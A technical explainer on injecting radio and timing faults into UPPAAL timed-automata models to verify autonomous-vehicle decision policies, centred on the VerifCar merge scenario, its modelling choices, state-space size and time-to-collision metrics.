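# Fault injection in timed automata models for testing how robust vehicle decision policies are

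## Decision policies, timed automata and injected faults

Fault injection in timed automata is a method for checking whether an autonomous vehicle still drives safely after a failure in the vehicle or in its radio link to neighbouring vehicles. An engineer models a traffic scene as a set of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and adds a defect to this model. A program called a model checker then searches all behaviours of the model for a collision. If one exists, the checker can return the run that leads to it, and the engineer can change the vehicle's rules and search again.

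Much of this work concerns communicating autonomous vehicles, which broadcast their planned trajectories and receive those of others. A vehicle's sensors can measure a neighbouring car's position and speed, but the car's intention, such as changing lanes in two seconds, is known only through messages, which can arrive late or not at all. *Modeling and checking robustness of communicating autonomous vehicles* (Arcile, Devillers and colleagues) modelled such vehicles in the model checker UPPAAL and injected several kinds of fault. *VERIFCAR* (Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel, 2019) then presented a fuller framework, VerifCar, for the same purpose.

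A simulator could inject the same faults, but each simulation follows only one path through the possible behaviours, as Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel (2020) point out in *VerifCar*. Vehicles whose messages take a varying time to arrive have a great many such paths. Model checking is also the usual choice in the wider field. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) counted it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed.

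### What a decision policy covers

A decision policy is the rule a vehicle uses to choose its next acceleration and direction. The inputs are the vehicle's own position and speed, the sensor readings of its neighbours, the last intention it received from each of them, and its route. The output is an acceleration (positive, negative or zero) and a direction (left, right or straight on). The vehicle applies the rule at a fixed rate, often ten times a second.

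The decision policy receives positions and speeds from perception, which computes them from camera and radar signals. Its decisions go to low-level control, which turns "move left and brake" into a steering angle and a brake pressure. VerifCar leaves out both perception and low-level control. Arcile and colleagues assume that sensor information is always accurate and immediate, and they model each vehicle as a rectangle that never rotates, so a decision to move left directly changes its sideways speed. Any collision in the model must therefore be caused by the policy or the messages, not by a misread camera image or a skid. For the same reason, proofs in the model do not cover a car with a dirty camera lens.

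Robot software is divided in a similar way. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues describe a typical robot as having three layers of software: a decisional layer that makes plans from goals, an executive layer that breaks a plan into elementary activities, and a functional layer that runs the hardware. They send badly timed requests to the functional layer and observe whether it protects itself. VerifCar's fault experiments test the decision policy instead. The hardware carries out every command, but the policy has to work with missing information.

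### Timed automata

Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, took the ordinary state-transition graph and annotated it with timing constraints over finitely many real-valued clocks. In the form that UPPAAL uses, a timed automaton has these parts:

- A *location* is a node of the graph, such as "message in flight" or "follower braking".
- A *clock* is a variable that grows with time. All clocks grow at the same rate, and a transition can reset a clock to zero.
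- A *guard* is a condition on a transition. The automaton may take the transition only while the condition holds.
- An *invariant* is a condition on a location. The automaton may stay there only while the condition holds.

Modelling a delay usually requires both a guard, which permits a transition, and an invariant, which forces one. For example, suppose a message takes between 30 and 40 ms to arrive, and a clock c starts at zero when the sender transmits. The location "in flight" has the invariant c ≤ 40, and the transition that delivers the message has the guard c ≥ 30. Delivery can then happen at any moment from 30 to 40 ms, and the model leaves the exact time open. The message could arrive instantly if there were no guard, or stay in flight forever if there were no invariant.

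A state is a pair (ℓ, v) of a location ℓ and a valuation v that gives each clock its current value. UPPAAL's reference semantics allows two kinds of step. A delay step of length d leads to (ℓ, v + d) if the invariant of ℓ holds throughout the delay. An action step follows a transition whose guard holds under v, resets the clocks that the transition names, and must end in a state that satisfies the new location's invariant. A run is a sequence of such steps.

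A search through the states of a timed automaton finishes, even though clocks take real values and there are infinitely many states, because guards and invariants compare clocks only with whole numbers. If two clock valuations agree on the whole-number part of every clock and on the order of the fractional parts, the same sequences of transitions are possible from both, so the search can treat them as one case. It also doesn't need to distinguish between clock values above the largest constant in the model, so only finitely many cases remain.

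Modelling traffic requires a network of several automata. Each vehicle can have its own automaton, and the automata interact through channels. When one automaton takes a transition labelled brake! on the broadcast channel brake, every other automaton with an open transition labelled brake? must take it at the same instant. According to UPPAAL's documentation, an automaton can send a broadcast even if no other automaton can receive it, so the sender never waits. Broadcast channels therefore suit radio communication and make receiver faults easy to model.

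Positions and speeds are harder to model because a clock can only run forward at rate one, so it cannot represent the position of a car that brakes. Modellers therefore store positions and speeds as integers and update them at short fixed intervals. Hybrid automata handle continuous motion directly, but they take longer to explore. Arcile and colleagues cite a hybrid model of two vehicles that took a few minutes to explore, even though only one vehicle made decisions and neither communicated. A hybrid model of two communicating trains took more than half an hour.

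### Queries and counterexamples

Behrmann, David and Larsen (2004), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal*, introduce the tool as a joint product of Uppsala University and Aalborg University for verifying real-time systems. Its user asks questions in a small logical language. Two forms carry most of the weight in what follows:

- EF p (which UPPAAL writes as E<> p) is true if some run reaches a state in which p holds.
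- AF p (A<> p) is true if every run reaches such a state sooner or later.

A[] p is true if p holds in every state that any run can reach. Safety questions take this form. For example, "no collision ever happens" is A[] not collision, which is equivalent to "EF collision is false". AF arrived means that every run reaches a state where the vehicle has arrived, though the moment may differ between runs. It is easy to misread as saying that the vehicle has arrived in all states.

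UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* explains that the search for EF p ends with a positive answer as soon as it finds one state satisfying p, while a negative answer requires exploring the whole state space. Finding a collision can therefore take less work than showing that none can occur. When a safety property fails, UPPAAL can output the run that violates it, step by step. This counterexample is often more useful than the verdict because it contains the exact order of messages and decisions that led to the crash.

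Statistical model checking, a related technique, uses many random runs to estimate the probability that a property holds, but does not cover all behaviours. The platoon case relies on this technique.

### Kinds of fault

A fault model specifies which faults may occur, where, when and for how long. A policy can only be called robust relative to a fault model, because every policy fails if enough goes wrong.

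Powell and colleagues divide invalid inputs by domain. In the value domain, the input itself is wrong, for instance because a parameter is out of range. In the time domain, the input would be fine at another moment but is unexpected or inappropriate in the system's current state. They also describe an earlier scheme for communication protocols, which has omission faults (lost messages), arbitrary faults (corrupted messages) and performance faults (delayed messages). If one adds the crash of a whole component, the list covers most of what can happen to a message between two vehicles:

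| Fault | What happens to a brake message | How to put it into the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It never arrives | Add a transition that discards it |
| Delay | It arrives intact but after its latest normal time | Raise the bound in the invariant |
| Wrong value | It arrives on time with a wrong deceleration in it | Add a transition that picks any value from a range |
| Wrong timing | It arrives in a state where the receiver should not act on it | Loosen the guard that kept it out |
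| Crash | The sender stops working and no further message comes | Add a transition into a location with no exit |

From outside, a vehicle whose computer has crashed resembles one whose transmitter has failed, because both stop transmitting. However, only the vehicle with the failed transmitter still senses, decides and steers.

Any of these faults can be transient or permanent. A burst of interference may block one message and then end, while a broken antenna loses every message. The repair depends heavily on which type of fault it is, as the brake example below shows.

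Component crashes are easy to model incorrectly. Time passes for all automata in a network together, and only while every invariant holds. If a dead radio is modelled by deleting the delivery transition from the "in flight" location above but leaving the invariant c ≤ 40 in place, the automaton has no way to leave the location before the limit, and time stops for the whole network at 40 ms. The checker then finds no later collision because no run continues past that point. A location that represents a dead component must therefore have no time limit. It is also worth checking in UPPAAL whether the model can deadlock before trusting a result that says it is safe.

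### A fixed flag or an optional transition

There are two common ways to put a fault into the model, and they support different conclusions.

The simpler one is a fixed flag, a Boolean variable such as receiver_ok that the modeller adds to the guard of every transition on which the follower receives a message. If receiver_ok is false from the start, those transitions are disabled for the whole run. The senders need no change because a broadcast does not wait for receivers. Such a flag can model the kind of experiment that Arcile and colleagues ran in VerifCar, where they turned off one vehicle's sender or receiver and compared the results with the normal case.

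An optional transition can model a fault without fixing when it occurs. Next to the transition that delivers a message, the modeller adds another that discards it, with the guard lost < k and the update lost := lost + 1. The automaton may take either, so the checker explores both delivery and loss for each message until k messages have been lost. The modeller can also represent a permanent fault that may begin at any time by having the optional transition set receiver_ok to false and including no transition that sets it back to true.

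The choice of k, the number of faults allowed, can change the result of a check. UPPAAL's documentation contains a toy automaton with locations named Fault, Recover and Workaround. On the first visit to Fault, a Boolean variable blocks the transition to Workaround, so the automaton must go on to Recover. Leaving Recover changes the variable, so on the second visit to Fault the automaton can cycle between Fault and Workaround forever. A check that allowed only one fault would find that recovery always follows, which is false with two faults.

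If the checker proves A[] not collision in a model with an optional loss transition, the proof covers normal operation as well as up to k losses. This is because the model's runs include all those in which the transition never fires, and these are exactly the runs of the fault-free system. The larger model is called an over-approximation of the fault-free system. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) applies the same principle to timing. It replaces "receives a message within 3 time units" with "receives a message eventually", and whatever holds of the agent program under this looser assumption also holds under the strict one.

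This works only if the transition is optional. In UPPAAL, an enabled transition blocks those with lower priority, and time cannot pass while a transition on an urgent channel is enabled. A loss transition with higher priority or an urgent channel would remove some of the fault-free runs, and the proof would no longer cover them.

If receiver_ok is fixed at false from the start, every run of the model has a dead receiver, so a safe result does not show that the healthy system is safe. The healthy system may even be less safe. For example, the policy may contain a mistake in the branch that handles merge messages, so that a follower speeds up when it should make room. A vehicle with a dead receiver never gets a merge message and never executes that branch. The checker therefore reports no collision, even though a vehicle with a working receiver could crash.

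This is easy to fix by checking the model once with each value of the flag, or by letting the first transition pick the value freely, which UPPAAL's selection labels allow. Neither method covers a receiver that works for a while and then fails, perhaps halfway through a lane change. The model needs the optional transition to represent that failure.

Fixed flags are still useful because they add little to the search, and if a collision appears when one flag changes, that flag's fault is clearly the cause. With an optional transition, a collision may have nothing to do with the fault, which the counter makes it possible to check. The query EF (collision and lost = 0) checks whether a crash can happen without any loss, and raising the number step by step gives the fewest losses that can cause one.

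### A late brake message

Suppose a follower drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a leader. When the leader starts to brake, it sends a message that takes 30 to 40 ms to arrive. The follower runs its decision policy every 100 ms. Arcile and colleagues use the same delay and decision rate by default in their fault-free experiments. In this example, the follower uses no sensor data and brakes only in response to the message, at its first decision after the message arrives.

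The model needs only three clocks. Clock c measures the time since the leader last sent the message, d the time since the follower's last decision, and x the time since the leader began to brake. The leader may begin to brake at any moment in the first 100 ms, so it can send the message at any point in the follower's cycle.

The best case is a message that arrives after 30 ms, just before a decision. In the worst case the leader brakes 60 ms after the follower's last decision and the message takes the full 40 ms. It then arrives at the very instant of the next decision. Two transitions are open at the same time, and the model allows either order. If the decision comes first, the follower decides without the message and drives on for another 100 ms. VerifCar's model has the same feature: Arcile and colleagues note that the order of a communication and a decision that fall at the same time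 can lead to different states. The follower's worst reaction time is therefore

40 ms + 100 ms = 140 ms,

and at 30 m/s it covers 4.2 m in that time. Suppose the specification demands a reaction within 150 ms. The query is A[] (follower not braking implies x ≤ 150), and the answer is yes, with 10 ms to spare.

Now add an optional transition that loses one message (k = 1), and let the leader repeat the message 100 ms after the first attempt. The repeated message arrives up to 140 ms after the leader began to brake, again possibly at the instant of a decision, and the follower may not react until

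100 ms + 40 ms + 100 ms = 240 ms.

By then the vehicle has covered 7.2 m. The 150 ms deadline no longer holds, and the checker returns a run in which the first message is lost. With k losses in a row, the bound becomes 140 + 100k ms. A delay fault can also break the deadline without any message being lost. If delivery may take up to 90 ms, the bound becomes 190 ms.

Whether a missed deadline leads to a collision depends on the gap between the cars, and a longer gap can make up for a transient fault. Suppose the gap is just long enough for a follower that reacts after 140 ms. One loss delays its braking by 100 ms. If it then brakes in the same way as before, it is never more than 3 m ahead of where it would otherwise have been, since it covers 3 m in 100 ms at full speed. Adding 3 m to the gap is therefore enough for one loss, and adding 6 m is enough for two in a row.

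No such figure exists for a permanent loss. With receiver_ok false from the start, the follower repeats its 100 ms cycle forever and never brakes, so AF (follower braking) is false. Once the leader has stopped, an extra 30 m of road delays the impact by only a second. The policy itself has to change, for example by adding a rule to slow down when no message has arrived from the leader for too long, or a second source of information. Real vehicles do have such a source. VerifCar's cars observe each other's speed and acceleration directly, so they can still detect that the car ahead has braked when their receiver is dead. They do lose information about each other's intentions, which makes lane changes the more interesting place to look for problems.

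### Robustness to faults and robustness to timing errors

"Robust" has two established meanings in this literature, and a search for "robust timed automata" mostly returns papers that use the meaning unrelated to component faults such as radio failures.

In VerifCar, robustness means robustness to faults. This follows the general engineering definition, which Powell and colleagues take from an IEEE standard: the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The modeller adds a defect to an exact automaton to test whether the policy still avoids collisions.

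In the theory of timed automata, robustness concerns whether a property of the model still holds under the imprecise timing of real hardware. For example, a model may react at exactly 100 ms while the processor reacts at 100.3 ms, measured by a clock that runs slightly fast. A property holds robustly if it still holds when every guard and invariant is loosened by some small amount Δ, or when the clocks drift slightly. Reynier's *Vérification de systèmes temporisés et distribués* (2007) treats this as a question of whether an automaton can be implemented, and gives an algorithm for robust verification of properties in linear temporal logic. Ody's *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (2017) extends the idea to recorded motorway traffic, where a property holds robustly if it still holds under timing errors of up to ε and position errors of up to δ.

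The brake example shows that a policy can be robust to timing errors but not to lost messages, or the reverse. Without losses, the 140 ms bound has two terms that can each grow by Δ, so the policy still meets a 150 ms deadline with timing errors of up to 5 ms, but a single lost message breaks this guarantee. If the deadline is instead exactly 240 ms and one loss is allowed, the ideal model meets it, so the policy is robust to that fault. But the bound now has three terms, and 240 + 3Δ exceeds 240 for any Δ above zero, so a clock error of even a microsecond breaks the guarantee.

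## VerifCar's model of a motorway merge

VerifCar represents a stretch of one-way motorway, the vehicles on it and the messages between them. Arcile and colleagues run all their radio-fault experiments on Scenario 1, in which three vehicles meet where a junction lane joins the motorway. They switch off a radio without changing the road, the automata or the starting positions, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing how the scenario works without faults.

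### Scenario 1

The road is 500 m long and 10.5 m wide. It has a left lane, a right lane and a junction lane, which runs beside the right lane from the start of the road. A barrier separates the junction lane from the right lane for the first 200 m. Vehicles can merge over the next 200 m, until the junction lane ends. All three vehicles aim to be in the right lane at the end of the road.

| Vehicle | Lane | Starting position | Starting speed | Clock at the start | First decision |
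|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 50 m | 20 m/s | 0 ms | After 100 ms |
| B | Right | 0 m | 35 m/s | 30 ms | After 70 ms |
| C | Junction | 20 m | 28.2 m/s | 70 ms | After 30 ms |

Speeds range from 0 to 40 m/s (144 km/h). A vehicle can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². During a lane change it moves sideways at a constant 1 m/s. If the three lanes are equally wide, a full lane change takes 3.5 s. In that time a car at top speed covers 140 m, most of the 200 m in which C has to merge.

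The starting values make this a hard case. If every vehicle accelerated at 3 m/s² up to top speed and ignored the others, C would reach the merging stretch after 5.08 s, B after 5.10 s and A after 5.35 s. B starts behind A in the same lane and would draw level with it after about 3.8 s, so B also has to move into the left lane on the way. At the start of the merging stretch, B and C would be side by side with A about 10 m behind them, and all three need the right lane. At least one has to give way, and which one does depends on what information each has about the others' plans.

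### One automaton for the road and one for each vehicle

Scenario 1 needs four timed automata, one for the environment and one for each vehicle. Each has its own clock. They share a data structure that holds every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and direction, and the intentions each vehicle has received.

The environment automaton moves the vehicles. It stays in one location, which has the invariant C₀ ≤ 100 ms and a transition back to itself with the guard C₀ ≥ 100 ms. The transition must therefore fire when the clock C₀ reaches exactly 100 ms. It resets the clock and calls update(), which computes new positions and speeds for all vehicles at once.

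Arcile's doctoral thesis, *Conception, modélisation et vérification formelle d'un système temps-réel d'agents coopératifs* (2019), includes the code of update(). The function also removes vehicles from the road in three cases: when they reach the end of the 500 m, when they pass the end of the junction lane without having merged, and when they hit the barrier. The second and third cases are failures, but a query about collisions between vehicles does not find them, so an engineer who cares about them has to write a separate query.

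A vehicle's automaton repeats the following cycle:

1. It waits until its clock reads 100 ms.
2. It calls decision(), which runs the decision policy and sets a new acceleration and direction. The same transition resets the clock to zero.
3. It waits between 30 and 40 ms, while the message with the vehicle's intention is on its way.
4. It calls communicate(), which copies the intention into the data of all vehicles, and goes back to step 1.

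The clock keeps running through step 4, so the next decision comes exactly 100 ms after the last one, however long the message took. One clock can therefore time both the decision and the message. Arcile and colleagues use the same automaton, but with different functions for deciding and communicating, for a roadside unit that sends orders to vehicles.

Before the first cycle, each vehicle's automaton passes through an urgent location, which is one where no time may pass. The transition out of it sets the clock to the starting value in the table above. These offsets matter a great deal, because they determine which messages arrive in time for which decisions:

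| Sender | Decides at | Message arrives at | Receiver that decides in or at the edge of this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 ms | 60–70 ms | B, at 70 ms |
| B | 70 ms | 100–110 ms | A, at 100 ms |
| A | 100 ms | 130–140 ms | C, at 130 ms |

In each row, the receiver's decision falls on one end of the arrival interval. As with the late brake message, either the decision or the arrival may come first, and UPPAAL has to follow both possibilities in every cycle. If all three clocks started at zero, the vehicles would decide together at 100 ms, and every message would arrive between 130 and 140 ms, well before the next decisions at 200 ms. The scene would then have only one possible course, which is why Arcile and colleagues chose different offsets.

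### Why updates come before decisions

A's decisions fall at 100 ms, 200 ms and so on, the same times as the updates. If the model did not fix their order, UPPAAL would explore some runs in which A decides using the old positions and others in which it uses the new ones. A car travelling at 35 m/s covers 3.5 m between two updates, so the two kinds of run could end quite differently. But a real car moves continuously, so the runs with the old positions correspond to no real situation, and a collision in one of them would be an artefact of the 100 ms steps.

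The model prevents this with a broadcast channel called k. The update transition sends on k, and every decision transition has to receive on k. A vehicle whose decision is due therefore has to wait for a signal from the environment automaton. When the signal comes from the update transition, the vehicle decides in the same step. According to UPPAAL's manual, the sender's instructions run before the receiver's, so the decision policy reads the updated positions.

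B and C decide between updates, at 70 ms and 30 ms past each full step, so they need a signal at those times too. A single extra transition would need the guard "the clock of A, B or C has reached 100 ms", but UPPAAL does not support "or" between clock conditions. Arcile and colleagues therefore give the environment automaton one extra transition per vehicle, all of which send on k. With three vehicles, the first is open if A is due to decide, the second if B is due and A is not, and the third if only C is due. All three also require C₀ < 100 ms, which closes them at the moment of an update. At most one is open at any time, so they add no choices to the search.

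If several vehicles are due to decide at the same instant, a single broadcast signal triggers all their decisions, so UPPAAL does not have to try every order. The order would make no difference, since the other vehicles learn of a decision only when the message arrives or when the next update changes the deciding vehicle's movement. An earlier version of the model synchronised automata in pairs. According to the two-page summary of VerifCar by Arcile and colleagues, switching to broadcasts made the automata much simpler and the checks faster.

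The function communicate() shares vehicles' intentions by copying them into shared data. Channel k doesn't carry these messages, although its name and type suggest that it does. To disable a vehicle's receiver, an engineer has to change the copying step, for instance by adding a flag that skips that vehicle. Removing the receiving end of k from the vehicle's automaton would instead prevent the vehicle from deciding. Its clock would then reach the 100 ms limit of the waiting location, and time would stop for the whole network.

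The 100 ms steps still leave a small timing error. Suppose B decides at 170 ms to brake as hard as it can. The update at 200 ms applies this braking to the whole step since 100 ms, so B loses 0.5 m/s. A real car braking from 170 ms would have lost only 0.15 m/s by then. Vehicles that decide between updates thus react up to 70 ms earlier in the model than on the road. A shorter step would reduce the error, but the number of states grows exponentially with the update rate.

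### The delay bounds in the article are swapped

In both the text and the diagram of the article on VerifCar, the location in which a message is on its way has the invariant Cᵢ ≤ MIN and the transition out of it has the guard Cᵢ ≥ MAX, where MIN and MAX are the shortest and longest delay. These conditions cannot work together, because with the values of Scenario 1 the automaton would have to leave the location by 30 ms but could not leave before 40 ms.

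C is the first vehicle to decide, at 30 ms, so its clock would reach the limit at 60 ms. No other transition is open at that moment, so time would stop for all vehicles before the first regular update, and a search for collisions would find none.

The working version has the invariant Cᵢ ≤ MAX and the guard Cᵢ ≥ MIN, as in the earlier example of a message in flight. The diagram in Arcile's thesis shows this version, but the text beside it repeats the swap. The same three researchers also put the bounds in the right places in the later formalism of *Dynamic exploration of multi-agent systems with timed periodic tasks* (Arcile, Klaudel and Devillers, 2019). It lets an action with the interval [a, b] happen while a ≤ c ≤ b, and lets time pass only while c < b.

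The mistake is almost certainly only in the description. The published results for Scenario 1 include vehicles that reach the end of the road after about 13 s, and a model that stops at 60 ms could not have produced them. The thesis diagram is therefore a better basis than the article for rebuilding the model.

### What a vehicle sees and what it has to be told

A vehicle senses the position, speed and acceleration of its neighbours but receives their intentions only by message. Each short message contains the lane the sender is aiming for and the time it will wait before it starts to change lanes. In Arcile and colleagues' example, the waiting time runs from 0 to 5 s in steps of 0.1 s, which gives 51 possible messages for a change to the left, 51 for a change to the right and one for no change, or 103 in all. The receiver combines the message with the sender's position and speed to predict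 the sender's trajectory, typically up to 10 s ahead. It recomputes this trajectory whenever it needs it, which keeps the stored data small.

The thesis is slightly inconsistent about what information a decision can use. Arcile writes that decision() can read only the vehicle's own record and the data it has received by message, which would exclude sensor readings. But in the fault experiments, a vehicle with a failed receiver still perceives its neighbours' movements, so the policy must also have access to sensor readings.

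A vehicle whose receiver has failed can therefore see a car drifting towards it from the next lane only once the drift has begun. Since a vehicle in the model moves sideways at 1 m/s, a warning that comes one second late can reduce side clearance by a metre.

### How the policy chooses

The decision policy tries combinations of an acceleration, a lane and a waiting time in a fixed order, and takes the first one that works. It begins by predicting the trajectories of all vehicles in front. It then goes through three nested loops:

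1. The outer loop runs through the accelerations, from the highest (3 m/s²) to the lowest (−5 m/s²).
2. For each acceleration, the middle loop runs through the lanes, starting with the one that the vehicle's route requires and continuing with those nearest to it.
3. For each lane, the inner loop runs through the waiting times, from zero upwards.

The policy accepts a combination if the resulting trajectory does not conflict with that of any vehicle in front. If the waiting time is zero, the vehicle starts moving towards the chosen lane at once. Otherwise it drives straight on and repeats the decision 100 ms later. With nine accelerations, three lanes and 51 waiting times, the policy tries at most 1,377 combinations. If all fail, the vehicle switches to an emergency behaviour.

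B's first decision in Scenario 1 illustrates the search. The figures here assume that the cars are 5 m long and 2 m wide, that B expects A to keep its speed of 20 m/s, and that the only required gap is the policy's default lateral safety distance of 0.5 m. B starts 50 m behind A, with 45 m of free road between them, and is 15 m/s faster. To pass A with that gap, B has to move 2.5 m to the left, which takes 2.5 s.

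The policy first tries an acceleration of 3 m/s² in the right lane, but B would run into the back of A whatever the waiting time. It then tries the same acceleration in the left lane. B would gain nearly 46 m on A in the 2.5 s it needs to move over, which is slightly too much, and waiting would make it worse. The barrier rules out the junction lane. The policy then lowers the acceleration to 2 m/s². The right lane still fails, but in the left lane B gains less than 44 m in 2.5 s and gets past. The search ends there, and B starts to move left while accelerating at 2 m/s².

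If the lateral safety distance were 1 m, B would need 3 s to move over. Even at constant speed, it would use up all 45 m in that time, so it would have to brake slightly. A larger distance makes the manoeuvre safer and slower. Arcile and colleagues later use this parameter to repair the policy after a fault.

The order of the loops affects safety. Because acceleration comes first, the policy accepts a lane far from the vehicle's route before it accepts a lower acceleration. It also gives priority to vehicles in front and considers those behind only if there is immediate danger. So when a vehicle moves into a lane ahead of a faster one, the faster one has to adapt, and it can do so early only if it has received the message.

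The policy is deterministic, so two vehicles with the same information make the same choice. All differences between runs of Scenario 1 therefore come from when messages arrive and the order of simultaneous events. Arcile and colleagues use the policy to illustrate their method and do not claim that it is a good one. A collision in their results shows a weakness in this policy, and another policy could be tested in its place.

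### How many states the model has

The model stores every physical quantity as a whole number of steps. The steps must be fine enough to avoid distorting the movement, but coarse enough to keep the number of states small enough to search. Arcile and colleagues choose an acceleration step of 1 m/s² and an update every S = 0.1 s, then derive the other steps from these.

In one update, a vehicle's speed changes by its acceleration times S. With whole-number accelerations, this change is always a multiple of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m/s, so a speed step of 0.1 m/s causes no rounding error. If A and V are the acceleration and speed counted in steps, the new speed is V + A.

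The position changes according to the usual formula

x′ = x + vS + aS²/2.

If one substitutes v = 0.1V and a = A, the change comes to (2V + A) × 0.005 m. A position step of 5 mm is therefore fine enough to avoid any rounding. Sideways, a vehicle moves 0 or 0.1 m per update, which gives a step of 0.1 m. The number of values for each quantity follows directly:

| Quantity | Range | Step | Number of values |
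|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | −5 to 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 9 |
| Speed | 0 to 40 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 401 |
| Position along the road | 0 to 500 m | 0.005 m | 100,000 |
| Direction | Left, straight on, right | – | 3 |
| Position across the road | 0 to 10.5 m | 0.1 m | 105 |

The product is about 1.1 × 10¹¹ states for one vehicle. Three vehicles have (1.1 × 10¹¹)³, or roughly 10³³, states, not counting the clocks.

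The total is this large mainly because each vehicle has 100,000 possible positions, and the model doesn't need to locate a car to within 5 mm. Arcile and colleagues therefore use a position step of 0.1 m, which is 20 times as large. Each vehicle then has 5,000 positions, and the total for three vehicles falls by a factor of 20³ = 8,000, to about 2 × 10²⁹. This is still far too many states to visit one by one, but UPPAAL only has to examine those that can occur. The policy allows very few of them from a given start, and a full search of the default case takes seconds.

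The coarser grid introduces a rounding error of up to 5 cm per update, or 0.5 m per second. Arcile and colleagues judge that this does not significantly affect the behaviour of the model, but the errors don't always cancel out. A car at a steady 20.5 m/s should advance 2.05 m per update. The code in the thesis rounds this to 2.1 m every time, so the modelled car travels at 21 m/s and is 5 m too far ahead after ten seconds. The error is zero at 20 m/s or 40 m/s.

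Scenario 1 is not very sensitive to this, because its vehicles spend much of their time either accelerating, which makes the error vary, or near top speed. A scene with long stretches at constant speed could be affected more. Arcile and colleagues recommend simulating with several step sizes, comparing each with the exact 5 mm version, and choosing the largest step with an acceptable error.

### Which faults the assumptions exclude

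Arcile and colleagues end their account of VerifCar with a list of six assumptions. Each one removes certain faults from the model, and a safe result does not cover the faults that are missing:

| Assumption | Faults that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Sensors are exact and immediate | A pedestrian or car that the camera misses, a wrong distance, a reading that comes late |
| Each vehicle decides at a constant rate | An overloaded computer that decides late or skips a decision, a clock that drifts, a computer crash |
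| Every message arrives within a fixed interval | A lost message, a delay without an upper limit |
| The longest delay does not exceed the time between two decisions | A message that arrives after the sender's next decision, two messages that arrive in the wrong order |
| Rotation, friction and inertia do not exist | A skid, a burst tyre, worn brakes, a slow response to the steering |
| The road is flat | A longer braking distance on a downhill stretch |

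Some of these are easier to relax than others. The fault experiments already drop the third one for a single vehicle by switching off its sender or receiver.

The fourth assumption follows from using one clock for two purposes, and it limits how long an injected delay can be. If an engineer raises the longest delay to 120 ms but leaves the decision period at 100 ms, a message still in transit after 100 ms can never arrive, because the automaton would have to enter the waiting location, whose invariant allows at most 100 ms. Time stops at 120 ms, and the search loses the runs the engineer wanted to examine. In their later formalism, Arcile and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the latest time at which an agent can finish its last action not exceed the length of its cycle. Delays longer than the decision period would require a separate clock for the message in VerifCar, and perhaps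 several clocks if more than one message can be in transit.

Sensor faults would require larger changes. The policy reads positions directly from the shared data, so the model has no separate sensor value that a fault could alter. An engineer would have to add one for each pair of vehicles and let it differ from the true value. Every possible error would then multiply the number of runs, and the model's speed depends on having few choices.

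Physical faults are the hardest to add. A vehicle in the model always achieves the acceleration its policy outputs, and its sideways speed jumps instantly from 0 to 1 m/s. Changing update() could model weaker brakes but not a skid, because the rectangle that represents the car cannot rotate.

The code implies two assumptions that are not on the list. The function communicate() copies the intention unchanged, so a message never contains a wrong value. It also writes to all vehicles in the same step, so a message from A always reaches B and C together. On a real road, a lorry between A and C might block the signal to C alone. Switching off C's receiver for the whole run can represent a permanent obstruction, but it also cuts C off from B. Modelling a brief obstruction would require an optional loss for each receiver.

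## How danger is measured, and what goes wrong without a fault

A collision query can only return yes or no, so it counts a near miss as safe. Arcile and colleagues therefore also compute the time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current velocity. A low TTC shows that a crash was close even if none happened.

### Time-to-collision in one and two dimensions

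For two cars in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap closes. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses this definition and sets TTC to infinity if the car behind is not faster. At the start of Scenario 1, B closes its 45 m gap to A at 15 m/s, so their TTC is 3 s.

Measuring danger in a merge requires lateral as well as longitudinal position, because two cars level with each other in neighbouring lanes may be safe or may touch side to side. For each pair of vehicles, Arcile and colleagues compute the time interval when they overlap along the road and the interval when they overlap across it. The vehicles touch only when both overlaps hold, so the time to collision (TTC) is the start of the intersection of the two intervals, or infinite if they do not intersect.

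Suppose two vehicles approach each other along one axis at closing speed w, with their centres a distance D apart. If L is the mean of their lengths (or widths, for the lateral axis), they overlap on that axis from time (D − L)/w to (D + L)/w.

In Arcile and colleagues' example, vehicle A is at (3, 6) with velocity (5, −2), and vehicle B is at (4, 2) with velocity (3, 0). Both are 2 units long and 2 units wide. Along the road, the centres are 1 unit apart and A catches up at speed 2, so the interval runs from

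(1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 to (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

The negative start means that the two already overlap along the road. Across the road, the centres are 4 units apart and A approaches at speed 2, which gives

(4 − 2)/2 = 1 to (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

The intersection is [1, 1.5], so the TTC is 1. At that moment A is at (8, 4) and B is at (7, 2), and A's side touches B's. The one-lane formula gives −0.5, which has no useful meaning here.

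If A drifted sideways at speed 1 instead of 2, the lateral interval would be [2, 6]. A would be clear of B's front after 1.5 time units, before the lateral overlap began, and the TTC would be infinite. A small change in speed can therefore move the TTC from a low value to infinity, so a large difference between two results does not always mean the manoeuvres were very different.

In the article's text, TTC is zero for two vehicles that are already in collision, but the algorithm in its appendix returns a negative number if they overlap and are still closing on both axes. A collision query should therefore test for TTC ≤ 0, not TTC = 0.

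### What the constant-velocity assumption leaves out

TTC does not account for later braking or turning. Two cars driving 5 m apart at the same speed have an infinite TTC. If the leader then brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower does not react, after one second the gap is 2.5 m, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the TTC is half a second.

This is a serious weakness in a warning system, which has to act on the present value. It matters less in a model checker, because the search evaluates TTC in every state of a run. If the leader brakes, the low values appear a few states later. But the search still misses the danger of two cars driving very close together at equal speed if the leader never brakes in any run of the model.

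Situations with the same TTC can also differ greatly in severity. A follower with closing speed v and time-to-collision T has to brake at at least v/(2T) to avoid hitting a car that holds its speed. With a TTC of 1 s, a closing speed of 5 m/s requires 2.5 m/s², which is easy. A closing speed of 15 m/s requires 7.5 m/s², more than the 5 m/s² that a vehicle in Scenario 1 can achieve, so only steering could prevent the crash. The study of electric vehicles reports this required deceleration, known as DRAC, alongside TTC.

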